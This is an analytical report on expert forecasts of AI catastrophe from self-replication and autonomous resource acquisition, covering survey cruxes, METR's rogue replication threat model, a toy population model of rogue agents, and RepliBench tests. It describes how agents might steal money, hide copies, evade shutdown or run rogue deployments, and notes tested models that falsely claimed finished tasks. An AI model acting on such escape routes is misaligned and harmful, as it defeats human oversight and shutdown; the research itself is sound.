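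A separate study included self-replication, but only as part of a larger category, "dangerous capabilities". Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts gave this category a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if organisations stay on their current course. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, the category combines self-proliferation with deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy and hacking, and includes harm by malicious people.

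The 21.5% is far higher than LEAP's 1% for mass death by 2030 under rapid progress, mainly because $100 billion of losses was enough to count as catastrophic. The median expert's answers about LEAP's smaller disaster, which has the same financial threshold, imply about a 16% chance by 2031.

### The three fixed scenarios

Combining LEAP's 10% and 2% into one overall forecast requires a probability for each scenario. The panel's first report presented 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. The forum writer titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", out of slow, moderate and rapid, as the best description of progress.

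The two numbers can differ considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Their best prediction is then that 22% of the panel will choose "rapid". The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because it can check a predicted vote in 2030 and because it trusts the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. It also said the mistake didn't affect its main findings. The effect on the estimated risk of mass death by 2100 is modest. Applying the 2% to every world without rapid progress gives a total of 3.8% if rapid progress has a 23% chance, and 2.8% if it has a 10% chance.

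Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with first noticing the error, also objected to the scenarios. Respondents had to choose one of the three. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard thought such an ambitious minimum could push people towards expecting faster progress. One of the institute's researchers replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

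The objection is now weaker for software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete programming tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% reliability. Its forecasters had expected AI to reach roughly that level by the end of the year.

For resource acquisition, a bigger limitation is that the scenarios change many things at once. With rapid progress, AI systems would be better at stealing money and hiding copies of themselves, but people would also give them more authority and have more dangerous tools to misuse. The difference between 2% and 10% combines all of these effects. To separate them, forecasters would have to say how their estimates would change if AI systems acquired resources on their own and everything else stayed the same.

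## Two studies of which events would change forecasters' estimates

In two earlier studies, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about single events rather than whole scenarios. Forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Several of the events involve AI systems gaining resources without permission or resisting shutdown. The answers come closest to a direct measurement of how much weight forecasters give to autonomous resource acquisition, although no more than 33 people answered.

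*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the adversarial collaboration between skeptics and people concerned about AI, which ran in April and May 2023. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed experts to find informative questions and then had forecasters rate them.

### Scoring a question

Both studies score a question by its value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate. Let D be the catastrophe and C the event in the question, such as a particular test result by 2030. Then

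value of information = P(C) × K(P(D | C), P(D)) + P(not C) × K(P(D | not C), P(D))

where K measures how far a new probability q is from an old probability p:

K(q, p) = q log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory. It is zero if the estimate doesn't change, and it grows with the size of the change.

Someone who puts the catastrophe at 0.1% is already nearly sure of the outcome, so no question can tell them much. To compare people with very different estimates, the studies divide by the value of a crystal ball that would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen:

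percentage of maximum = value of information ÷ [−P(D) log P(D) − (1 − P(D)) log(1 − P(D))]

With base-10 logarithms, that maximum is about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1% and 0.24 for someone at 25%, roughly seventy times as much.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the score with an invented forecaster called Alice. She gives a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does so, she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her answers imply that she would otherwise lower it to 15.7%, because (20% − 35% × 28%) ÷ 65% = 15.7%. The value of information is

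0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

Her maximum is 0.217, so the question scores 2.1%. That is about as high as the best questions scored among the concerned participants, though it seems low for a question whose answer would move her estimate by 4 or 8 percentage points.

### How the adversarial collaboration worked

The 11 skeptics had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's earlier tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers began their search for these participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

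Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and find cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

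By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the definition. Like the tournament's questions about deaths, the study's question may therefore miss much of the risk from AI that steals money and uses hidden servers.

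### The crux about replication, resources and deactivation

METR, an organisation that tests whether leading AI systems have dangerous abilities, was still called ARC Evals when the study began. The crux asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art models have the ability to do all of the following:

- "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication"
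- "effectively acquire resources"
- "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'"

These correspond closely to autonomous replication, resource acquisition and persistence. But the question is whether an evaluator concludes that a model has these abilities, so a model judged capable of all three would count even if it never tried them. A model that escaped might not count if no evaluator published a conclusion.

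The table compares this crux with two others that have "power-seeking" in their names. Every figure is a group median.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance it happens | Catastrophe by 2100 if it does | If it doesn't | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds all three abilities | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
| | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| "Power-seeking" | Concerned | 15% | 18% | 21.3% | 0.08% |
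| | Skeptics | 5% | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| "Power-seeking shutdown" | Concerned | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 0.38% |
| | Skeptics | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% |

If an evaluator found all three abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would be ten times as high as if no evaluator did, but still only 1%. The two groups would still be 24 points apart, so most of the skeptics' doubt is about what happens after AI systems have these abilities. Their reasons were familiar from the tournament and included the difficulty of killing everyone and a dangerous AI's need for advanced robots.

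Unlike a chain of steps, the study has estimates for both "yes" and "no", so we can calculate how much of the risk comes from cases where the finding occurs. If we treat each group's medians as one person's answers, those cases contribute 25% × 25% = 6.25 percentage points of the concerned group's 23.3%, or 27% of it. For the skeptics, they contribute 0.01 points of 0.109%, or 9%.

In the concerned group's forecasts, the finding occurs in about a quarter of worlds, and those worlds contain about a quarter of the risk, so the finding hardly distinguishes dangerous worlds from safer ones. In the skeptics' forecasts, it occurs in only 1% of worlds, but those worlds contain 9% of the risk. If the finding were certain, the skeptics' estimate would be multiplied by about nine and the concerned group's by only 1.07.

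The concerned group's medians are misleading, however, because its members disagreed about whether a "yes" would be bad news. One participant, whom the report calls Xander, would have gone from 35% to 45% because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Others would have become less worried, because catching these abilities by 2030 would show that evaluators' tests worked, and governments might respond. These increases and decreases largely cancel out in the median, but each still counts towards that person's own score.

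A single forecaster who gave the concerned group's median answers would score 0.05%, while the group's median score was 1.35%. For "Power-seeking shutdown", the group's median score was instead the lower of the two. A forecaster who gave the median answers, 30% after a "yes" and 17.8% after a "no", would score 1.7%, while the group's median score was 0.38%.

### Why "avoiding deactivation" was hard to forecast

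Being able to evade deactivation could mean copying itself to a rented server before the model's developer closes an account, or surviving a determined search by several governments. Wesley, a concerned participant, said that his forecast varied "massively" with what the question required. James, a skeptic, pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that the question did not require it to use them outside a test or harm anyone. He added that a "yes" would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

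Participants may also have interpreted "yes" in line with what they already believed. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who expects dangerous AI could imagine a system resisting powerful governments, while someone who doesn't could imagine one that meets the criteria on a technicality. If so, the 25% and the 1% are partly answers about different events, and a skeptic who saw the system the concerned participants imagined might well give an estimate above 1%.

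### How one question could close 5% of the gap

The study also measured how much each question would be expected to narrow the disagreement between a skeptic and a concerned participant, for all 121 possible pairs. The evaluator question, which participants answered in both a ten-minute and an hour-long version, was the most effective for 49 pairs. No other question was the most effective for more than seven.

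The finding that one top crux would close about 5% of the gap comes from the middle pair in this ranking, a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe now | If "yes" | If "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| **Gap between them** | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

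If the answer were "yes", they would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's estimate would barely change. They would disagree less only if the answer were "no", because Yael would be somewhat reassured by seven more years of AI progress without these abilities.

To weight the two outcomes, the study combined Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into a single 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then

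22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

which is about 1 point smaller than today's. The published reduction is slightly larger, 5.35% or 1.2 points, because the study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converts the result into percentage points.

Even this small convergence depends on combining the two people's probabilities. With Yael's 31.5% alone, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to become less worried on average. With Blake's 15% alone, it falls to 20.9 points, because Blake thinks Yael is overestimating the chance of a "yes".

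The result also varies greatly between pairs. Answering the same question would close 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a skeptic who gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant who gave it 55%. They disagree much more about what evaluators will find by 2030, so they would learn more from the answer.

### Other questions about power-seeking

The "power-seeking" question was whether someone would demonstrate that a large model could deceive human experts over a sustained period. A "yes" didn't require the model to gain anything. The concerned group's median estimate was lower after a "yes" than after a "no", perhaps because some members again took the discovery as a sign of good testing. The question scored only about 0.1% in each group.

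"Power-seeking shutdown" is closer to resource acquisition. The question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy a system that had cost at least $10 million, after it had sought power in at least one of several ways, such as taking a large amount of computing power, opening a bank account or crypto wallet, or spreading copies of itself. It scored higher than "power-seeking" among the concerned participants but lower among the skeptics.

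The evaluator question scored higher than both in each group, probably in part because it requires a combination of abilities that would make a system hard to stop. If a developer shut down a system over one suspicious wallet, the skeptics would see that as people dealing with the problem.

Academic support for the theory behind power-seeking would not have changed the median participant's estimate. One question asked whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. Another asked for four peer-reviewed examples, in different fields, of AI models doing something similar. Both questions had a median score of zero in each group. The ten-minute explanations suggest that the wording of the second question was part of the problem. One participant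 thought the examples would be easy to produce, and another said it depended entirely on who was judging.

The skeptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would change their estimates in response to demonstrations. This is roughly what we would expect from people who already accept that resources are useful to an AI system but doubt that it could get and use them on a dangerous scale.

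### The power-seeking warning shot

For the conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each person described events that would change their estimate of how likely AI is to reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters and 11 concerned experts rate a selection of them. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of that population collapse at 0.25%, and the concerned experts put it at 16.8%.

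The "power-seeking behavior warning shot" question is nearly the same as "power-seeking shutdown", but has a deadline of 2050 and a minimum development cost of $5 million. A short summary of the question mentions "hoarding resources" and "propagating itself". The full criteria also include manipulating people, hacking, and taking control of infrastructure or weapons, and any one of these behaviors is enough.

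| Event | Group | Average chance | Risk multiplied by, if it happens | Average percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking warning shot, by 2050 | Superforecasters | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
| | Experts | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| AI autonomous purchasing, by 2030 | Superforecasters | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% |
| | Experts | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |
| AI blocks many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | Superforecasters | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
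| | Experts | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |

If no power-seeking warning shot happened by 2050, the experts would multiply their risk estimate by 0.6. Applied to their average estimate, this would lower it from about 17% to 10%, whereas a warning shot would raise it to 24%. They consider the event about as likely as not.

The event could occur without a system gaining a lasting foothold. Carlsmith's easily corrected system with the Bitcoin wallet might be enough for a "yes". A system that copied itself onto servers unnoticed would not count, because its developers would have no reason to try to disable it. The multipliers of 2.4 and 1.4 therefore apply to attempts that people detect. A successful attempt that nobody could reverse might have a much larger effect.

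### Authorised purchasing as a comparison

The purchasing question began with an expert's suggestion that AI autonomously buying over $1 million of goods or services a year would be a warning sign. The final version replaced that threshold with three alternatives, any of which would be enough:

- An executive at a large company says that AI handles at least 40% of its purchasing autonomously.
- Companies in the S&P 500 index complete an average of 10% of their purchasing without direct human involvement.
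- AI products that make complex purchases autonomously have at least a million users or $10 billion in sales.

In all of these cases, people have given the AI permission to spend money, so its power is granted. The superforecasters found the question almost uninformative. They gave the event a 35% chance, close to the 38% they gave the power-seeking warning shot, so the difference in the two questions' scores comes from what they thought each event would mean.

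This supports keeping granted power separate from autonomous acquisition, but the experts' answers support it less clearly. Among the questions they rated with a 2030 deadline, purchasing ranked second and raised their estimates more than the power-seeking warning shot did. Only four experts rated the purchasing question. They may have seen widespread purchasing as a sign of rapid progress, or as a step towards people handing over too much power.

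The question about AI blocking access to money, voting and other necessities had the highest score of any 2030 question in both groups. This also fits poorly with the idea that forecasters worry only about power AI takes for itself, because governments and companies could give AI systems the authority to do all of this. One superforecaster accounts for most of that group's result. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their p(doom) estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, if it happened. The other seven would hardly have changed theirs on average.

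McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters about combinations of events, which the adversarial collaboration hadn't done. Seven of them considered the power-seeking warning shot, the blocked access, the feasibility of extinction-level pathogens, and an AI disaster that kills over a million people without an adequate response. Their average risk estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Asking about combinations is useful because such events probably occur together, so adding up separate scores would count some of the same evidence twice. For example, an AI system that can gain resources on its own is presumably also better at other dangerous things.

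### Small groups and unstable answers

All eight superforecasters in the conditional trees study had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. The conditional trees study drew its experts from the adversarial collaboration's list of candidates. Each expert answered only some of the questions, and five rated the power-seeking warning shot. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between questions' average scores was statistically significant in either group.

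The evaluator question did somewhat better. For the concerned group, it was one of the few questions that still ranked high after Rosenberg and colleagues allowed for chance. For the skeptics, it ranked second by percentage of maximum but eighth by absolute value of information. These rankings can differ because the two medians can come from different people.

More time for thought also changed the answers. In the ten-minute version of the evaluator question, the concerned group's median chance of a "yes" was 40%, and the skeptics' median score was 0.05%. In the hour-long version, which had almost the same wording, these figures were 25% and 0.90%. On another question, about two AI disasters with increasing numbers of deaths, the concerned group's median estimate after a "yes" fell from 37% in the short version to 17% in the long one. One participant's estimate was 90% and another's was 6%.

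Another weakness of the "no" estimates in the adversarial collaboration is that forecasters didn't give them directly. The researchers calculated them from each person's overall estimate, the chance they gave of a "yes" and their estimate after a "yes", as in Alice's case, so any carelessness in those three answers affects the "no" estimate. The researchers dropped 13 answers, about 2% of the total, for inconsistencies.

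Averages create similar problems in the conditional trees study. A forecaster who gives an event a 38% chance can't multiply their risk by more than 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, if it happens. The superforecasters' average multiplier of 2.4 for the power-seeking warning shot is close to that limit. If one person held both averages, 91% of their risk would come from cases where the event happens, and the question would score about 9%. The actual average score was 1.59%, so the large multipliers probably came mostly from people who considered the event less likely. The 91% is therefore not a sound estimate of how much risk depends on power-seeking.

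There is also some evidence that people don't change their minds in the way they predict. The concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. But three of the six who lowered their estimates during the project attributed the change to the growing response to AI risk.

### Information value and causal importance

A question can be informative about the risk of a catastrophe even if the event it describes would not help cause one. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered everything else that would probably be true if the event had happened. If an evaluator found that AI could replicate, gain resources and evade deactivation, a skeptic might become more worried mainly because AI had advanced faster than expected. The skeptic could still think that any eventual catastrophe would come from an engineered disease or a war. Preventing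 AI systems from acquiring resources would then reduce the risk by much less than the tenfold difference suggests.

The reverse can also happen. In an invented example, a forecaster has a p(doom) of 20%, believes that every route to doom requires AI systems to gain resources on their own, and is 99% sure that they will. Preventing this step would remove the whole 20%. But a question about whether the step will happen scores only about 0.4%, less than a third of the evaluator question's score among the concerned participants, because the forecaster is already almost certain of the answer.

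The 2030 deadline lowers the scores further. A concerned participant could believe that AI systems will be able to sustain themselves by 2040 and that this will be decisive. That person would see a "no" in 2030 mostly as a delay, which may partly explain why the group's median estimate after a "no" was still 22.8%.

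## METR's model of AI agents surviving on their own

The evaluator question in the adversarial collaboration described abilities that METR was already trying to measure. METR calls the combination "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). Adaptation means the agent changes its methods when people or technical problems get in its way. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, which METR published in November 2024, describes how ARA could become dangerous. In its scenario, AI models become available outside their developers' control, and agents running on those models earn money, obtain computing power, grow in number, resist shutdown and cause harm.

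Dividing the step like this makes it easier to see which part someone doubts. A person could be confident that an agent can pay for one server but doubt that agents could pay for 100,000. Someone else could accept both and still doubt that the agents would threaten human control.

### Why METR tested for replication

METR's co-founder Beth Barnes told Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that METR wanted to find the easiest way for AI systems to do great damage without depending on particular humans. Barnes reasoned that a system would have to be extremely capable to cause a disaster if people confined it to a few computers and could switch it off at any time, but could cause one with lesser abilities if it could accumulate resources, learn from all its copies and keep running. A test for replication should therefore give a warning before confined systems become dangerous.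 Barnes said METR was interested in replication because it was looking for the earliest prerequisite, and didn't think replication was the most likely source of most of the risk.

Replication also makes safety tests less informative. Evaluators have a fixed budget for testing whether a model can, for example, design a biological weapon. A model with many copies and billions of dollars could spend far more on the same problem, so its failure in the evaluators' test would be weak evidence that it couldn't succeed.

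If Barnes is right, failing a replication test is more informative than passing one, because failure suggests that an agent couldn't do much harm on its own in the outside world, while a pass only removes one obstacle. An agent that fails could still do harm with access that its developer gave it.

AI companies adopted similar ideas under other names. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces Anthropic's discussion of model agency to METR's ARA, and compares ARA with OpenAI's "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation". All of these concepts include replication. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed replication as an ability that would require safeguards, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by the security lab Palisade Research.

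METR's concern is broader than autonomous resource acquisition as defined here. METR's example testing protocol (2024) covers agents that can do serious harm from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck. The agent doesn't need to escape or develop bad goals by itself, since a person could steal the model and tell it to do damage. Barnes gave the example of a small group that orders a model to take over all the computing power it can, which is misuse, at least at first. The Palisade study separates misuse from cases where an agent acts on its own initiative, and notes that such an agent faces additional barriers. The same person can therefore assign a higher probability to "rogue replication" than to the step in Carlsmith's argument.

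### Paying for a large population

An agent has to earn enough to cover its computing costs or take computing power without paying. If running one agent cost $1 an hour (an invented figure), 100 agents would cost about $880,000 a year and 100,000 agents about $880 million.

METR's protocol lists as an open question what hundreds of thousands of roughly human-level agents might do to gain power once they were fairly hard to shut down. Running 300,000 agents at a dollar an hour each would cost $2.6 billion a year. One agent's ability to cover its own costs is weak evidence that a population could raise that much, because each additional agent has to find new customers or victims.

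A rogue agent might not earn enough from honest work to cover its computing costs, because it would compete with legal copies of similar models. That competition should push the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the model. For example, a legal provider might pay $1 an hour for computing power and charge customers $1.10. If a rogue agent pays $1.30 because it can't deal openly with the cheapest suppliers, it would lose 20 cents an hour by matching that price. Stealing money or computing power would cover the loss, but would give the victims a reason to investigate.

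The agents also need a model to run on. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe three options, each with a different weakness: using stolen access to a commercial AI service, installing a freely available model on computers the agents have broken into, or copying out their own weights. *Personality self-replicators* focuses on agents that use commercial services and so never have to copy or run a model themselves. This takes much less skill, but the provider could cut them off.

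Copying a large model is easy to notice. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly says an agent might have to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it broke into a new machine. He expects even moderate monitoring to make replication much harder than it was in Palisade's tests. Smaller models would be easier to move, but they would probably be worse at earning money and avoiding detection.

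### When a population grows and when it dies out

Crawley and Tanaka model rogue agents the way an ecologist models an animal population. The population gains members when agents set up new agents and loses them when agents run out of money, lose access to computers or get shut down. The key factor is whether the gains exceed the losses.

In the simplest version, the agents work separately. Let N be the number of agents, q the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds, κ the average number it adds if it does, and μ the fraction of agents lost in the same period. The expected change per period is

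N × (κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ ÷ κ and shrinks if q is smaller, whatever its starting size. If each success adds one agent and a fifth of the agents disappear in every period, the threshold is 20%. After 50 periods, the population would be about twelve times as large with a success rate of 25%, but only about 8% of its original size with a success rate of 15%.

But if agents cooperate by sharing discoveries and dividing up the work, the chance of success can rise with their number, so a large group may grow even if a small group of the same agents would die out. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

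Crawley and Tanaka model the agents' task as a search through many possible sequences of actions, in which each additional step multiplies the number of possibilities. Extra agents help, but with diminishing returns. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, their assumptions give a larger group a success probability of

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−g)

where g is larger when agents cooperate well and when extra searching pays off more. Setting p(N) equal to μ ÷ κ gives the population size at which growth begins:

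critical size = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − μ ÷ κ)]^(1 ÷ g)

In the invented example, suppose 100 cooperating agents have a 10% chance of success, each success doubles the population, and g is 0.05, which means each doubling of the group makes failure about 3% less likely. The critical size is then about 1,050 agents. If better models raised the 100 agents' chance of success to 15%, the critical size would fall to about 340. If defenders instead doubled the losses from 20% to 40% per period, it would rise to about 330,000.

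Crawley and Tanaka offer a toy model, not a prediction of real populations. They assume that computers and other resources never become scarce, and that each agent's chance of being shut down doesn't depend on how many agents there are. Both assumptions favour growth. If larger populations were easier to detect, losses could catch up with gains again, and the population would level off.

The model is still useful for thinking about probabilities. A forecaster who gives 50% to "the population grows" is probably unsure which side of a threshold the world will be on, rather than expecting the population to grow half as fast. A modest improvement in defences or in the agents' abilities could move the world across that threshold. The model also implies that tests on a few agents can't rule out growth in a larger group. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled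 environments and estimating the critical size again for each new generation of models.

The results of Palisade's public simulator depend heavily on its assumptions. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that one of Anthropic's Opus models produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulator. Starting from a single agent, that means doubling about every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at that rate would bring the total to 169 million. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable computers, but in reality they would soon run out. The researchers call the result an upper limit. In the tests used for the simulation, the computers had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack. A real rogue agent would have to find vulnerable machines with sufficiently powerful chips.

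### Could rogue agents keep up?

A population of agents that spends billions of dollars is also easier to find than one hidden agent, because it leaves more financial records and more victims. Governments already pursue large criminal organisations, but police rarely eliminate them completely. Stopping agents spread across several countries would require cooperation between governments that might disagree about how serious the problem was. In one of Palisade's tests, an agent left copies of itself in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

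But governments could prevent a catastrophe without removing every copy. If they kept the agents to a tiny share of the world's computing power, the agents could persist for years, like some computer viruses, without coming close to controlling humanity. Aschenbrenner's blockades and missiles would be a poor way to find the last hidden server, but they might be enough to keep that share small.

A stolen model also becomes outdated. The Palisade study cites METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. If the rogue agents did not improve while legally operated AI systems kept improving at that rate, the legally operated systems could complete tasks eight times as long after one year and 64 times as long after two. Their owners would also have far more computing power and could use the newer systems to strengthen defences.

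Rogue agents might keep up by switching to newer models that developers had released or failed to protect. They would then depend on other people's progress, which may be enough to survive but would make it hard to overtake the best-equipped laboratories. If they tried to improve their own models, they would face the limits on computing power and secrecy that Carlsmith describes.

The ageing problem would matter less if people agreed to stop or slow AI development over safety concerns. Rogue agents could ignore the agreement and use the time to catch up. A government strong enough to enforce a pause could presumably also restrict their access to chips, though it might find them harder to police than companies with employees and offices. In this respect, resource acquisition could matter most in scenarios where people have otherwise responded sensibly to the risk.

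### Surviving and taking over

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if AI systems could replicate reliably, humans could permanently lose control of them, because monitoring them or shutting down servers would no longer work. This is a good reason to expect such agents to persist, but Aschenbrenner's objections to a takeover would still apply even if nobody could remove them.

How much replication adds to a p(doom) estimate depends heavily on how likely surviving agents are to take over. Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance that agents will establish a lasting population by some date, but one thinks such a population would have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe and the other thinks 50%. If a convincing demonstration raised both forecasters' 10% to 40%, the risk of catastrophe from such a population would rise from 0.5% to 2% for the first and from 5% to 20% for the second.

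METR's priorities suggest it didn't consider replication the main danger. The 2024 protocol describes the ability to acquire, pay for and maintain computer chips at scale as a component of some extreme risks, and says that AI systems doing AI research by themselves might be "of even greater concern". Barnes told Filan that METR was then thinking a lot about AI research, because systems that greatly accelerated it could quickly bring about any other danger people were worried about.

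An AI system working inside a leading laboratory also has advantages that an escaped one lacks. The laboratory pays for its chips, gives it access to the newest models and wants it to improve them. If the system is misaligned, it might do more damage by sabotaging that work than by leaving. Many authorized AI systems could be in such positions while a population of rogue AIs was still struggling to pay for servers.

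80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a later METR study, led by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra in 2026, of whether AI agents could start "rogue deployments" inside the companies that build them. For the study, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. According to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

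This combines persistence with granted power. The agent would be using its developer's computers without permission, but it could reach them only because the developer had put it to work there. The result doesn't transfer directly to agents on the open internet, which have to find their own hardware. They are also harder to search for, because a company can search its own data centres much more easily than governments can search the world's computers.

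### Which stages have probabilities

Forecasters have estimated probabilities for the abilities and for detected attempts, but not yet for the stages that would turn those abilities into a lasting and dangerous population of AI agents.

| Stage | Published probability | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models become available outside their developers' control | None | Developers already release some capable models for anyone to download |
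| Agents can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% among concerned forecasters and 1% among skeptics, by 2030 | An evaluator would have to report all three abilities |
| An agent seeks power and its developers try to disable it | 54% among experts and 38% among superforecasters, by 2050 | Any one of several kinds of power-seeking would count |
| Agents earn enough to support a large population | None | METR treats paying for chips at scale as a subject for investigation |
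| Gains exceed losses for long enough to matter | None | Crawley and Tanaka's toy model and Palisade's upper limit |
| The population survives a determined effort to remove it | None | METR's finding about deployments inside companies in early 2026 |
| The surviving agents cause a catastrophe | None | Forecasts of catastrophe if an evaluator finds the three abilities |

We can't simply multiply the two sets of forecasts, because they have different deadlines and the second doesn't require the abilities in the first. The forecasts of catastrophe after an evaluator's finding don't fill the last row either, because the finding wouldn't mean any agents had escaped.

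METR's 2024 protocol includes one numerical judgement about catastrophe. It scores a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. If a model scored below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using it, releasing it or scaling it up by as much as four times would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. The protocol does not estimate how quickly the risk rises for scores above one hour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that by August 2025, GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes. That figure comes from a later METR measure with a different scoring method, but models have clearly passed the one-hour level.

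## Evidence from capability tests and incidents

Few of the stages in METR's model have published probabilities, but several organisations have tested whether AI agents have the abilities those stages require. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *RepliBench* in 2025 to measure the abilities an agent would need to replicate itself. The results were fairly reassuring. Results from 2026 are less reassuring, though they cover some of the abilities much better than others.

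### RepliBench

AISI imagined an agent spreading copies of itself across the internet and worked backwards to the abilities it would need. It adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the failures that must combine to cause it. AISI identified four abilities this way and tested them with 20 groups of related tasks.

| Ability | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
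|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Good at cloud accounts and cryptocurrency payments, but failed every identity check of the kind banks use |
| Obtaining model weights | Copy a model's weights to another server | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto computers | Set up a working copy that can then set up another | Could start cloud servers, but struggled to install copies reliably |
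| Persistence | Run a network of machines to a fixed specification | Struggled to keep agents running for long |

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. A model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 7% chance of success on each attempt to score 50%. A model could fail up to nine times in the test without consequences, but a real bank might report the second false identity to the police.

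AISI concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. It expected scores on the identity checks to rise as image generation improved.

AISI takes failure on some of the tasks as a sign that a model probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that passes them all might still fail to combine them. AISI also used simulated banks and cloud providers that weren't trying to catch the model. The scores could be too low, however, because some models noticed the simulation and refused to continue, or claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started.

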